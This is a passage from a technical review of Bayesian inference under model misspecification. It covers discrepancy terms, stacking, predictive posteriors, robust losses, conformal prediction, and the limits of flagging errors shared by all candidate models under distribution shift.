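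Another explanation is a bad prior. In the earlier example, a penalty on large slopes, equivalent to a prior centred on zero, pulled the average estimate from 2 to 1.6 with 100 data points. Raising only the likelihood to the power of 10 makes the data count as 1,000 points and moves the estimate to 1.95. The improvement comes from weakening the prior, and a better prior would achieve the same with w = 1. Raising the prior to the same power as well would leave the estimate at 1.6, so in this simple model the explanation works only if the prior is not tempered too. In a neural network, a narrower posterior also changes the averaged prediction, so the effects of tempering the likelihood alone and tempering the whole posterior are harder to separate.

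Data augmentation may also contribute. Developers often train image classifiers on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each photograph. These copies contain more information than one photograph but less than the same number of independent ones, so it is unclear how much each photograph should count in the likelihood. If an analyst counts it once, a larger w may be closer to the right value. Finally, sampling a posterior over millions of parameters is difficult, and changing w could partly compensate for sampling errors.

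These explanations can all be true at once, but they can be tested in different ways. If curation is the cause, the benefit of a large w should shrink when the labels are unfiltered. If the prior is at fault, the benefit should shrink with a better prior, and if augmented copies are responsible, it should shrink when they are removed. Under each explanation, w = 1 failed because part of the model or the calculation was wrong, and the larger w compensated for the error without fixing it.

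Better average predictions also do not show that the narrower posterior's uncertainty matches its errors more closely. A large w makes the sampled networks agree more at every input, including those where they make the same mistake.

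## Changing the model or the target of inference

A learning rate changes how quickly the posterior narrows, but not which candidate model it settles on. Other repairs add a term to the model or replace the criterion that inference optimizes. Some keep the uncertainty from vanishing as the data grow. Adding a term can also recover a parameter's true value if the analyst knows something about the mechanism the model leaves out.

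### Adding an error function

In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed making the model's error part of the model. They write each observation as

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where η is the output of a simulator with parameter θ, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ is an unknown function that stands for everything the simulator gets wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian-process prior with mean zero, which allows many smooth shapes, and inferred it together with θ.

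*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the residuals of the fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern. The U-shaped residuals of the straight line fitted to x² meet this condition, but the commute residuals do not, because they show no pattern against any input the analyst recorded.

### A machine with missing friction

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) tested the method on a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator ignores friction and predicts work of βx. The real machine produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), so the true β is 0.65, but friction reduces output by a sixth at an effort of 4.

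Without a discrepancy term, estimating β means fitting a straight line through the origin. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the results for three ranges of effort, with posterior standard deviations in parentheses:

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
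| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations, the true value is almost 7 standard deviations away in the middle column and 17 in the last. The estimate of 0.656 is close by luck, and more data from the same range would move it towards 0.605.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) quotes the posterior means that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan obtained with a discrepancy term:

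| Prior for the discrepancy | 31 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Informed | 0.641 | 0.638 |

The vague prior gave a worse estimate than modelling no discrepancy, which gave 0.570 with 31 observations over nearly the same range. But O'Hagan reports that the posterior under the vague prior was much broader and did not get worse with more data, although it still missed the true value.

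The data cannot correct this estimate because every β fits them equally well with a suitable discrepancy:

δ(x) = real output at x − βx

Unlimited data would reveal the real output within the observed range, but not how to divide it between the two terms, so the prior has to determine the split. The informed prior was based on what an engineer might know about friction. It set the discrepancy and its slope to zero at zero effort, and made the discrepancy decrease at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. If the discrepancy starts with a slope of zero, β must equal the real machine's initial slope, which is 0.65.

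The vague term was more useful for prediction. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, within the range of the data, were good and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, more observations at efforts up to 4 did not help. Similarly, a discrepancy term would let the straight-line analyst learn the curve between 0 and 1. But if the prior allows the discrepancy to change over distances much shorter than 1, the discrepancy learned there has almost no effect on the prediction at x = 2. That prediction returns to the fitted line, with whatever extra width the prior provides.

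### How much prior knowledge is enough

Weaker knowledge about the discrepancy can still help. *Physical Parameter Calibration* requires the discrepancy to average zero over a range that the analyst chooses. For the simple machine, using the whole range of efforts from 0.2 to 4 gave an estimate of 0.574, and using only efforts up to 1, where friction matters less, gave 0.629. A third constraint gave the true value of 0.650 exactly, but choosing that constraint required knowing the true value.

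The same study estimated gravity, whose true value was 10, from a falling ball with a simulator that ignored air resistance. With 61 observations, the estimate averaged 7.64 when the discrepancy had to average zero over the full one-second fall, and 8.86 when this constraint applied only to the first half. Restricting the constraint in this way, based on the knowledge that air resistance matters less early in the fall, removed about half of the error.

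An analyst can also express this kind of knowledge in the Gaussian process itself. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, part of a course for nuclear physicists, uses the covariance

K(x, x′) = c² (x x′)^r exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The discrepancy then has a prior standard deviation of c·x^r, which increases with x if r is positive. The length ℓ controls how quickly the discrepancy can change.

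Adding a discrepancy term does not guarantee coverage. Nuclear TALENT's *Example* on collisions of heavy atomic nuclei estimates the viscosity of the hot matter they produce. In one test, adding a discrepancy term helped a little, but the 95% intervals still missed the true viscosity at most temperatures. A flexible discrepancy term can also account for too much of the data. Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, point out that the calibrated simulator sometimes fits the data poorly on its own.

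### Weighting models by their predictions

If prediction is the goal, an analyst can stop looking for the best model and look for the best combination. Stacking, an older method for combining point estimates, does this with weights chosen by cross-validation. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole predictive distributions. With the log score, the weights aₖ are non-negative, add up to one and maximize

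Σᵢ log [ Σₖ aₖ · p(yᵢ | the other observations, model k) ]

Each model predicts an observation it was not fitted to, so fitting noise does not help it. The researchers use an approximation to avoid refitting every model for each observation.

When the fair coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior puts nearly all its probability on the 0.6 model rather than the 0.4 model, and bagging still gives the 0.6 model about 90%. Stacking gives it a weight of 60%, because the combined forecast then has a probability of heads of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, the observed frequency. The weight is the model's share in the best combined forecast, not the probability that the model is true.

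Stacking works here because the truth lies between the two models. If the models were 0.40 and 0.42, stacking would give all the weight to 0.42 and the forecast would still be too low. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, adds that weighted averages cannot reproduce data generated in certain other ways, such as by convolution. Suppose a trip consists of a train ride and a walk, and each model describes how long one of them takes. The total time is the sum of the two, but stacking could only forecast the time as if each trip were either a ride or a walk.

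For point predictions, *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) mentions that dropping the requirement that model weights add up to one may improve performance when no model is true. If two models' predictions are both 20% too low, weights that add up to 1.25 correct them. This correction is reliable only to the extent that the same pattern of errors holds in new data.

### Scoring the average instead of the candidates

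The same idea can apply to every parameter value in one model. As described earlier, the ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimizes

average under q of [−Σ log p(yᵢ; θ)] + KL(q, prior)

This criterion scores each candidate separately and then averages the scores. To optimize the combined forecast, one averages the candidates' probabilities first and then takes the logarithm:

−Σ log [average under q of p(yᵢ; θ)] + KL(q, prior)

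By Jensen's inequality, the first term of the second criterion is never larger than that of the first. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) argues that the gap between these terms is why ordinary Bayes can predict badly with a wrong model. Spreading q across candidates never improves the average of their scores beyond the best single score, so with enough data the best q puts all its weight on one candidate.

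The straight line fitted to x² shows the difference. The noise has variance 0.01, and the squared gap between the line and the curve averages 0.0056, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075. Suppose q keeps the slope at 1 but gives the intercept a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

- Under the ordinary criterion, the spread adds 0.0056 to each candidate's average squared error. Dividing by twice the noise variance gives a loss of 0.28 units per observation.
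- Under the predictive criterion, the averaged forecast has variance 0.0156, which matches the actual scatter around the line. Compared with a single line, it gains 0.057 units per observation.

With 10,000 points, the same spread worsens the first criterion by about 2,800 units and improves the second by about 570. The KL term for a fixed spread doesn't grow with the data, so it cannot reverse either result. The predictive posterior therefore stays spread out.

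Masegosa does not optimize the predictive criterion directly. His method minimizes an upper bound on the forecast's expected loss. This bound equals the ordinary criterion minus a term for how much the candidates' probabilities vary:

average over new data of [variance of p(y; θ) under q / (2 × largest possible p(y; θ)²)]

The bound requires the candidates' probability densities to have a finite maximum, which excludes arbitrarily narrow bell curves. In an example where the data were noisier than the model assumed, the method's distribution over the intercept stayed spread out while the ordinary posterior concentrated.

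He also tested ensembles of small neural networks on two image datasets. All members started with the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, so only the variance term could make them differ. The ensembles gave held-out data higher probability than single networks did. Versions that used one simple distribution over the weights also beat ordinary variational Bayes in most tests, but none beat a single network at classifying CIFAR-10 images. The networks had only 20 hidden units, and Abe and colleagues later found that rewarding disagreement can harm ensembles of large networks.

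### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, developed the general theory of such posteriors. They allow other scores in place of the logarithm and distinguish the following cases of misspecification:

- It is trivial if no mixture of candidates predicts better than the best single one.
- It is non-trivial if some mixture does.
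- It allows convex recovery if some mixture reproduces the true distribution exactly.

The rainy town is a trivial case, with a true frequency of 50% and candidates of 60% and 70%. Every mixture of the candidates predicts between 60% and 70%, so the posterior concentrates on 60%. If the candidates were 40% and 60%, an equal mixture would recover the true frequency.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that, when misspecification is non-trivial, their posterior predicts better in large samples than a generalized posterior built from the same score. The two differ little when the model is correct. In their theorems, n observations have a total weight of only about √n, and the prediction error approaches its limit at a rate of roughly log(n)/√n.

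One experiment used simulated regression data in which the coefficient was randomly 2 or −2 for each observation. A mixture of two candidate models reproduces these data. The new posterior represented the variation in the coefficient, but the generalized posterior did not. A second analysis modeled success as a function of distance for 5,988 golf putts. The ordinary posterior concentrated around one curve, and its predictions treated that curve as almost certain, unlike those of the new posterior.

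The spread of such a posterior measures how much outcomes vary, not how uncertain their average is. In the commute example, the posterior would put half its probability near 20 minutes and half near 50. This gives a good forecast for a random day, but its standard deviation is 15 minutes, while 100 trips determine the average to within about 3 minutes. The forecast also doesn't indicate which days are wet.

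SafeBayes is designed to produce the concentration that Masegosa blames for poor predictions, so the two approaches also conflict. Each makes sense for its own goal. Because of hypercompression, an analyst who needs the curve should be cautious about optimizing the average.

The guarantee of calibrated predictions requires convex recovery. Without it, the predictions still differ from the truth, however much data there is. In the straight-line example, the spread of intercepts gives intervals that cover about 95% of new outcomes between 0 and 1, as fitting the noise level does. But at x = 2, the line's error is 2.17, and the spread of intercepts adds a standard deviation of only 0.075. Letting the slope also vary normally raises this to about 0.27, which is still only an eighth of the error.

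These posteriors are also harder to compute. They generally have no explicit formula, and each new observation requires a new optimization instead of a simple update. The usual method simulates many interacting parameter values. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximation whose density can be calculated at any parameter value, so standard sampling methods can be used.

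Shen and colleagues developed a related method in *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD* (2024) for deterministic simulators, which always give the same output for the same parameters. They score predictions by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions using the average similarity of their samples. This score also limits the influence of outliers.

### When the data contain almost no noise

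Misfit matters most when there is too little noise to mask it. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies fast models that approximate slow calculations, such as computing the energy of a group of atoms. These calculations have almost no noise, but no setting of the fast model's parameters matches all their results.

If the noise has standard deviation ε, a single straight line loses about 0.0056 / (2ε²) units per point because of its misfit to x². This is 28 units for ε = 0.01 and 2,800 for ε = 0.001. To keep the loss from growing like this as ε shrinks, a distribution over lines must give enough probability to lines that pass through each point. Swinburne and Perez prove more generally that, for every training point, the distribution must include parameters that reproduce it exactly, although no single setting reproduces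 them all.

For models that are linear in their parameters, they find the best fit that passes through a given point:

θₓ = θ* + [residual at x / h(x)] · A F(x)

Here θ* is the ordinary best fit and F(x) lists the inputs to the model, such as 1 and x for a straight line. A is the inverse of the average of F Fᵀ, and h(x) = F(x)ᵀ A F(x) measures how unusual the point x is. The analyst can use all these fits as an ensemble or, for more cautious bounds, sample uniformly from a box that contains them.

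They tested the box on a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters. The share of 10,000 held-out values outside the predicted range fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew. The predicted average error was 23% too high. The calculation took about 20 minutes on one processor core. In a test on a metal alloy, the method slightly underestimated the largest errors.

Because the uncertainty is in the parameters, an analyst can carry it through a later simulation. The energy of a defect, for example, is the difference between the energies from two similar simulations, whose errors partly cancel. Combining separate error bars for the two energies would ignore this cancellation and usually overstate the uncertainty.

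The condition applies to points like those in the training set. Suppose the straight-line analyst observes x² without noise between 0 and 1. The best line through the point at x = 1 has a slope of 1.25 and predicts 2.25 at x = 2. The best line through the point at x = 0 has a slope of 0.75 and predicts 1.5. The other fits in the ensemble give predictions between these two, so the ensemble misses the true value of 4 at x = 2, even though it includes the truth at every training point.

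### Losses that limit outliers

Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss can also change which candidate counts as closest. With a bell curve of fixed width, an observation's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance. Huber's loss limits this pull. For a residual r and a threshold k, it is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

In the earlier example of one 500-minute commute in 100, the average is 39.65 minutes, but Huber's loss with a threshold of 20 minutes gives 35.2. Tukey's loss is flat beyond its threshold, so a distant observation has no pull at all. Another option, the β-divergence, replaces −log p(y; θ) with

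−p(y; θ)^β / β + (1 / (1 + β)) ∫ p(u; θ)^(1+β) du

For a bell curve of fixed width, this stays finite as p approaches zero, while −log p does not.

Jewson explains that many such losses would recover the true parameter, though less precisely, if the model were correct, but that they lead to different parameters when it is wrong. Which parameter is right depends on the question. For example, 35.2 is a better answer if the 500-minute trip is a recording error, but 39.65 is correct if the trip really happened and the analyst wants the average.

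A more traditional approach keeps the likelihood but gives it heavier tails, for instance with a Student's t distribution. Jewson cites a 2023 study that found cases in linear regression where even these tails were too light to eliminate the influence of outliers.

A robust loss can also hide a missing mechanism. If the colleague cycles on 60% of days, Tukey's loss with a threshold of 20 minutes gives an estimate of 20 minutes and treats every bus trip as an outlier. The x² example has no outliers to remove. The curve's distance from the line y = x is symmetric around the middle of the range, so Huber's loss gives the same slope of 1 as squared error. The line's height may change a little, but the error at x = 2 remains between 2 and 2.25.

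### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps the model and builds intervals from its errors on held-out data. The split version has the following steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of m observations.
2. Fit any model f to the training set.
3. Calculate the absolute error |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| for each calibration point.
4. To get coverage of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it Q.
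5. For a new input x, report the interval f(x) ± Q.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, Q is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration points and the new point is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. Without ties, it is among the 95 smallest with probability exactly 95%. Ties can only increase coverage.

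This argument makes no assumption about the model. A bad model gives wide intervals, but they still have the stated coverage. That coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new points. With 99 calibration points, the coverage from any one set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

Average coverage can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose the colleague takes the bus on only 4% of days and the model always predicts 20 minutes. With plenty of data, the 95th percentile of the errors comes from the dry days, so the intervals can contain 95% of all trips without containing a single bus trip. In general, a 95% guarantee allows zero coverage for any group that makes up at most 5% of cases.

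If the analyst knows the groups, calibrating each one separately gives each its own guarantee. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points from the group, because with fewer the required rank k exceeds m. Separate calibration does not help with unrecorded groups. Another variant divides each error by the ensemble's disagreement at that input, which makes the intervals wider where the members disagree more. It keeps the average guarantee, but the intervals can still be too narrow where the members share an error.

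Conformal intervals cover new outcomes, not parameters. With Pagano's faulty detector, they would cover future readings correctly but would not reveal that the estimated signal strength is wrong.

For the straight line fitted to x², Q is about 0.24. Coverage between 0 and 1 averages 95%, with the same shortfall at both ends as in the earlier calibration check. At x = 2, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.1, but the outcomes average 4. The guarantee does not apply there because a point at x = 2 is not exchangeable with calibration points between 0 and 1.

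## Which shared errors can be flagged from one data distribution

Every method that uses only data from the training distribution has limits like that of conformal prediction at x = 2. Whether such data can reveal an error shared by all the candidates depends on where the error is.

| Where the error is | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| At inputs like the training inputs | A straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 | Held-out labels |
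| Outside the support, the region where the training distribution can produce data | The same line at x = 2 | Labels from that region |
| In a relationship that has changed since training | A commuter buys a rain suit and stops taking the bus | New labels |
| In the labels themselves | Every doctor misreads the same kind of fracture | An independent measurement of the truth |

The residual and calibration checks can find the kind of error in the top row, given enough data and a test for the right pattern. No amount of training data is enough to find the other kinds.

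### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose two possible worlds, A and B, produce training data with the same distribution but differ at some input x. An analyst fits a model and calculates a warning score for its prediction at x. The score may come from an ensemble, a posterior, held-out data or a second model that predicts errors, and the calculation may involve random choices. Its only source of information is the training data, so the score has the same distribution in both worlds. If the analyst raises an alarm whenever the score passes some threshold, then

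P(alarm in A) = P(alarm in B) = p

If the prediction at x is right in A and wrong in B, the chance of a false alarm in A is p and the chance of missing the error in B is 1 − p. These add up to one for any method and any size of data set, so no method does better than tossing a coin to decide whether to raise the alarm.

The same problem applies to intervals. Suppose two worlds have different true values but produce the same distribution of data sets. If an interval contains the true value in 95% of data sets in each world, it must contain both values in at least 90% of them. In those data sets, it must be at least as wide as the distance between the two values.

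For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x everywhere in A, but in B it changes to y = x + 2(x − 1) beyond x = 1. As before, the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 points, the fitted line predicts about 2 at x = 2, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.005. This is right in A, but the true value in B is 4, so the error there is 2, or about 380 posterior standard deviations.

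This line leaves no pattern in its residuals, unlike the U shape left by the line fitted to x², because the model is correct between 0 and 1. Apart from chance failures, it passes every check on the training data: the intervals have their stated coverage, the curvature H equals the slope variance J, and the errors are only noise, so a second model can't predict them. Adding an x² term doesn't help either, because its coefficient comes out near zero and the prediction at x = 2 is still about 2, give or take 0.03.

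A Bayesian can still get a warning by including both worlds in the prior. If the prior gives B a probability of 10%, the posterior does too, because the 10,000 points are equally likely in both worlds. The standard deviation of the prediction at x = 2 is then 0.6 instead of 0.005. If the prior probability of B were 0.1%, the standard deviation would be 0.06. The warning comes entirely from the prior, since the data don't change the probability of B.

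### An ensemble that agrees on 50%

The hidden-bit example, in which all training data are at input 0 and the bit fixes the label at input 1, is a smaller case of the same thing. Young also studies a noisy version, in which that label matches the bit only 90% of the time. Entropy measures the uncertainty about that label. In natural-logarithm units, or nats, it divides as follows:

total 0.693 = randomness 0.325 + ignorance of the bit 0.368

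Someone who knew the bit would still have 0.325 nats of uncertainty, the entropy of an event with a 10% probability. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic uncertainty, and an exact Bayesian calculation gives this value for a training set of any size.

Young compared the true value with an estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks, calculated as the entropy of their averaged forecast minus the average entropy of their separate forecasts. The estimate was 0.231 early in training but had fallen to 0.00035 by the end, about a thousandth of the true value.

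The networks had all converged on the best available forecast, a 50% chance of either label, so the ensemble was not overconfident about the label itself. But it misjudged how much of the uncertainty more data could remove. Eight networks give the same output whether they agree on 50% because the bit is unknown or because they have learned that the label is a fair coin flip. A user would conclude that there is nothing left to learn at input 1, when a few labels from there would remove most of the uncertainty. The early estimate of 0.231 was no more informative, since it came from the random starting weights.

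Young's theorem about this collapse covers networks trained across many simulated problems, some with each value of the hidden bit. In an ordinary deep ensemble trained only on data from input 0, disagreement at input 1 would instead depend on the starting weights, as in the linear models.

An analyst could instead train one network to report its own epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over probabilities. Young cites a 2022 proof by Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman that minimizing a loss does not reward faithful reports of this uncertainty. Suppose one report says the chance of rain is certainly 50%, and another says it is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. A log loss on the averaged probability is the same for both reports. Averaging the log losses of the separate probabilities gives the second report a higher loss, as it did for the two coins in the SafeBayes example.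 Training therefore either does not distinguish between the reports or favours the first, which expresses no epistemic uncertainty, even if the second is accurate. Repeated labels for the same input could distinguish the two reports where the analyst can collect such labels.

### What labels from elsewhere can add

In the noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, the remaining epistemic uncertainty falls on average from 0.368 to 0.146 after one label at input 1, to 0.013 after five and to less than 0.001 after ten. In general, if labels at input 1 differ from the bit with probability ε, Young proves that k of them leave at most

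(2√(ε(1 − ε)))^k

For ε = 0.1, this is 0.6^k. In the bent-line example, one measurement at x = 2 would be enough, because in world B it would be about 20 noise standard deviations from the prediction.

Training data that rarely include a region are little better than data that never include it. If one example in a million comes from input 1, a training set of 10,000 examples has only a 1% chance of containing one, and the average epistemic uncertainty is still 0.366.

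Young disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. That definition comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, which itself makes an exception for inputs unlike the training data. Young concedes that few researchers would defend the literal definition, but notes that many systems are built on it. For example, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the usual source, which does not help determine the hidden bit. Young would separately report the uncertainty that more of the same data can remove and the uncertainty that requires a different source. That seems right for anyone deciding what to measure next, although estimating the two parts requires a prior that includes the relevant worlds.

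More data from the usual source can even increase the epistemic uncertainty elsewhere. Write J for the hidden factor, Y for the unknown label, D for the training data and I for the information that one quantity carries about another. If D alone carries no information about J, then

I(J; Y given D) = I(J; Y and D together)

Adding data can never lower the right side, so it can never lower the epistemic uncertainty on the left. In one of Young's simulations, two kinds of random curve behaved identically within the range of the data but varied by different amounts beyond it. The epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the range rose from 0.0115 with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32.

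Young tests the hypothesis that the usual data cannot help at a given input. If that is true, the epistemic uncertainty there should never fall as the data grow, so a clear fall is grounds to reject it. Each run compared 8,000 simulated data sets of 2 points with 8,000 sets of 24 points, and rejected the hypothesis if the average uncertainty fell by more than 0.021, a threshold that keeps the chance of a false rejection below 5%. The test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs where the data could help and in none of the ten where they could not.

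The test has serious limits outside simulations. Seeing no fall in the uncertainty proves little, because it may be falling slowly or may not have started to fall. In another of Young's examples, it rose until there were about 12 points, then declined. The test also requires the exact epistemic uncertainty, which the analyst can calculate only with a full list of the possible worlds. Ensemble disagreement can't replace it, because disagreement can shrink while the exact uncertainty stays the same. Young leaves open whether any weaker test would work for a model whose prior is unknown.

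When a system's own decisions determine which inputs it will meet, those are the inputs to collect. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proposes a way to learn a model of a machine in order to control it. The method repeatedly runs a controller that works well in the current model, collects data from those runs and from separate exploration, and updates the model with the new data. If the controller exploits a mistake in the model, the next round of data includes the situations where the mistake matters. The method's guarantee doesn't require the real machine to be among the candidate models, but some candidate must fit the collected data well and the exploration must cover the right situations.

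### When unanimity guarantees a correct answer

A cautious method could answer only where every candidate that fits the data gives the same answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse this method for noise-free labels in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. If the true rule is among the candidates, it fits the training data perfectly. The method then answers only where the other fitting candidates agree with the true rule, so every answer it gives is correct.

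They also prove that no other method with this guarantee can answer more often. Suppose a method answers at an input where two candidates that fit the data disagree. Either candidate could be the truth, and the training data would be the same in both cases, so the method would give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

With finitely many candidates, unanimity is common. For 100 candidates and 1,000 training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the method answers for at least 92.8% of new inputs from the same distribution. The method may never answer if there are infinitely many candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct such a case using straight boundaries between two classes of points. They show that the same kind of classifier can still answer often if the points come from a mixture of bell curves.

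The guarantee holds only if the true function is among the candidates (realizability). In a noise-free version of the bent-line example, y = x is the only straight line that fits the training data. If all the candidates are straight lines, there is therefore no disagreement at any input, and the method's answer at x = 2 is wrong in world B. If the candidates also include lines that bend at x = 1, their predictions differ beyond that point, and the method gives no answer at x = 2.

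*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies the same principle to learners that receive their data one case at a time. A KWIK learner, named after the paper's title, must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it observes the outcome only when it answers "I don't know". It can give that answer only a fixed number of times. The paper's example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker.

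Suppose there are three regulars, Ann, Bo and Cy, so the two roles can be assigned in six ways. When Ann comes alone, these assignments predict different outcomes, so the learner answers "I don't know" and observes a fight, which means Ann must be the instigator. When Ann and Bo come together, the learner again doesn't know, and the evening is quiet, so Bo must be the peacemaker. From then on, the learner always has an answer.

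Suppose that Cy also starts fights, which none of the six assignments allows. The learner wrongly predicts a quiet evening every time Cy comes alone. Because it no longer answers "I don't know", it stops observing outcomes and never discovers the mistake.

Li and colleagues note that if the observations eliminate every candidate, the truth must be outside the list. Under their rules, however, this cannot happen when outcomes are yes-or-no. The learner observes an outcome only when the candidates disagree, so at least one candidate will have predicted it correctly. The bar owner could avoid this problem by also recording what happens on the nights when the learner is sure.

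Li and colleagues left open the case where the truth is not among the candidates. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, later found that learning in this case can be substantially slower, even in simple problems. For classifiers that may decline to answer, El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, prove the weaker guarantee that the accepted answers match the best candidate's. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) points out that this guarantees zero error only under realizability, when the truth is among the candidates. Otherwise, the accepted answers include the best candidate's mistakes.

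These results suggest deliberately building an ensemble from candidates that fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) does this for systems that learn from recorded decisions, when an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the decisions and their results. Even unlimited records can then fit several models that assign different values to the same course of action. The method trains an ensemble of such models and treats their disagreement as a separate kind of uncertainty. This is closer to the Bayesian with two worlds in the prior than to a standard deep ensemble, and it shares that Bayesian's weakness, because the members can differ only in ways the designer has allowed for.

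### Unlabelled inputs from the new setting

An analyst often has inputs from the place where the model will be used before anyone knows the outcomes. For example, a hospital may have this month's scans but not yet the diagnoses. The analyst can use these inputs to tell the two worlds apart only if the worlds differ in which inputs occur, not just in the labels.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how useful unlabelled inputs can be when a classifier may decline to answer. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% on the training distribution could be wrong every time in a new setting, if all the new inputs fall in the small region where it makes mistakes. Each input might look ordinary on its own, but the full set of unlabelled inputs shows that many of them are concentrated in one region that the training data hardly cover.

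Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another candidate that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Decline to answer wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more such candidates.

The search cannot end while h still makes many mistakes on the remaining new inputs, because the true rule would then be a candidate of the kind described in step 2: it agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it wherever h is wrong. This argument again assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, and it also assumes that the rule is the same in both settings.

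Under these assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the sum of the error rate on new inputs and the share of inputs from the training distribution that the method rejects. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the new inputs after inspecting the classifier. It is of order √(d/n) for n examples, where d measures how rich the set of candidates is. Without a shift, the error would be of order d/n. They prove that no method can avoid this increase. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the rate is about 3% with a shift and 0.1% without one.

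The share of new inputs that the method rejects has no such limit, and it may reach 100% if the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method when the training data under-represent a group, because the rejections could fall mostly on that group. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

If the best candidate is wrong on a share η of cases in both settings, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If that share is 1%, errors and rejections could therefore total about 10%, again leaving out constants. A small amount of misspecification can lead to many more errors and rejections under a shift than without one.

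In a simple experiment, the training data were lower-case handwritten letters and the test data were a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of the algorithm that ignores the labels and looks only for differences between the training and test inputs had high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

The same search would not help the analyst whose candidates are all straight lines. None of them matches the fitted line between 0 and 1 and departs from it at x = 2, so the search finds nothing to reject. A much simpler check is to reject any input above 1, because it is outside the range of the training data. This check requires no model, and it flags x = 2 in both worlds. The flag is a false alarm in world A, as the proof requires, but an analyst who would lose more from a missed error than from an unnecessary refusal may accept that.

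*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a related framework in which the learner accepts or rejects a new setting as a whole, rather than each input. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It may reject the setting only if the inputs have shifted. If it accepts, it must provide a classifier whose error in the new setting is close to the lowest possible. Both requirements are needed to rule out a learner that always accepts or always rejects.

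The definition also requires the learner to accept with high probability whenever the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so such a method cannot detect a change in the labels alone. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the colleague takes the bus exactly when it rains. A classifier learns to predict this perfectly from the weather. The colleague then buys a rain suit and cycles every day. The weather has not changed, so the learner has to accept, but the classifier is now wrong on every rainy day, which is half the time.

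This does not contradict the guarantee, because the standard for "nearly the best possible" allows for it. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), which extends the approach to neural networks, the standard includes the quantity

λ = smallest value, over all candidates, of (error in the old setting + error in the new one)

On wet days, any fixed rule is wrong either before the purchase of the rain suit or after it. Wet days are half of all days, so λ is at least 0.5, and the guarantee permits an error rate of at least 50%. If the relationship stays the same and the candidates include it, λ is zero. But nobody can calculate λ from unlabelled inputs, so a learner that accepts cannot report what error rate its guarantee permits. One recorded trip on a wet day would reveal the change.

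### Errors in the labels

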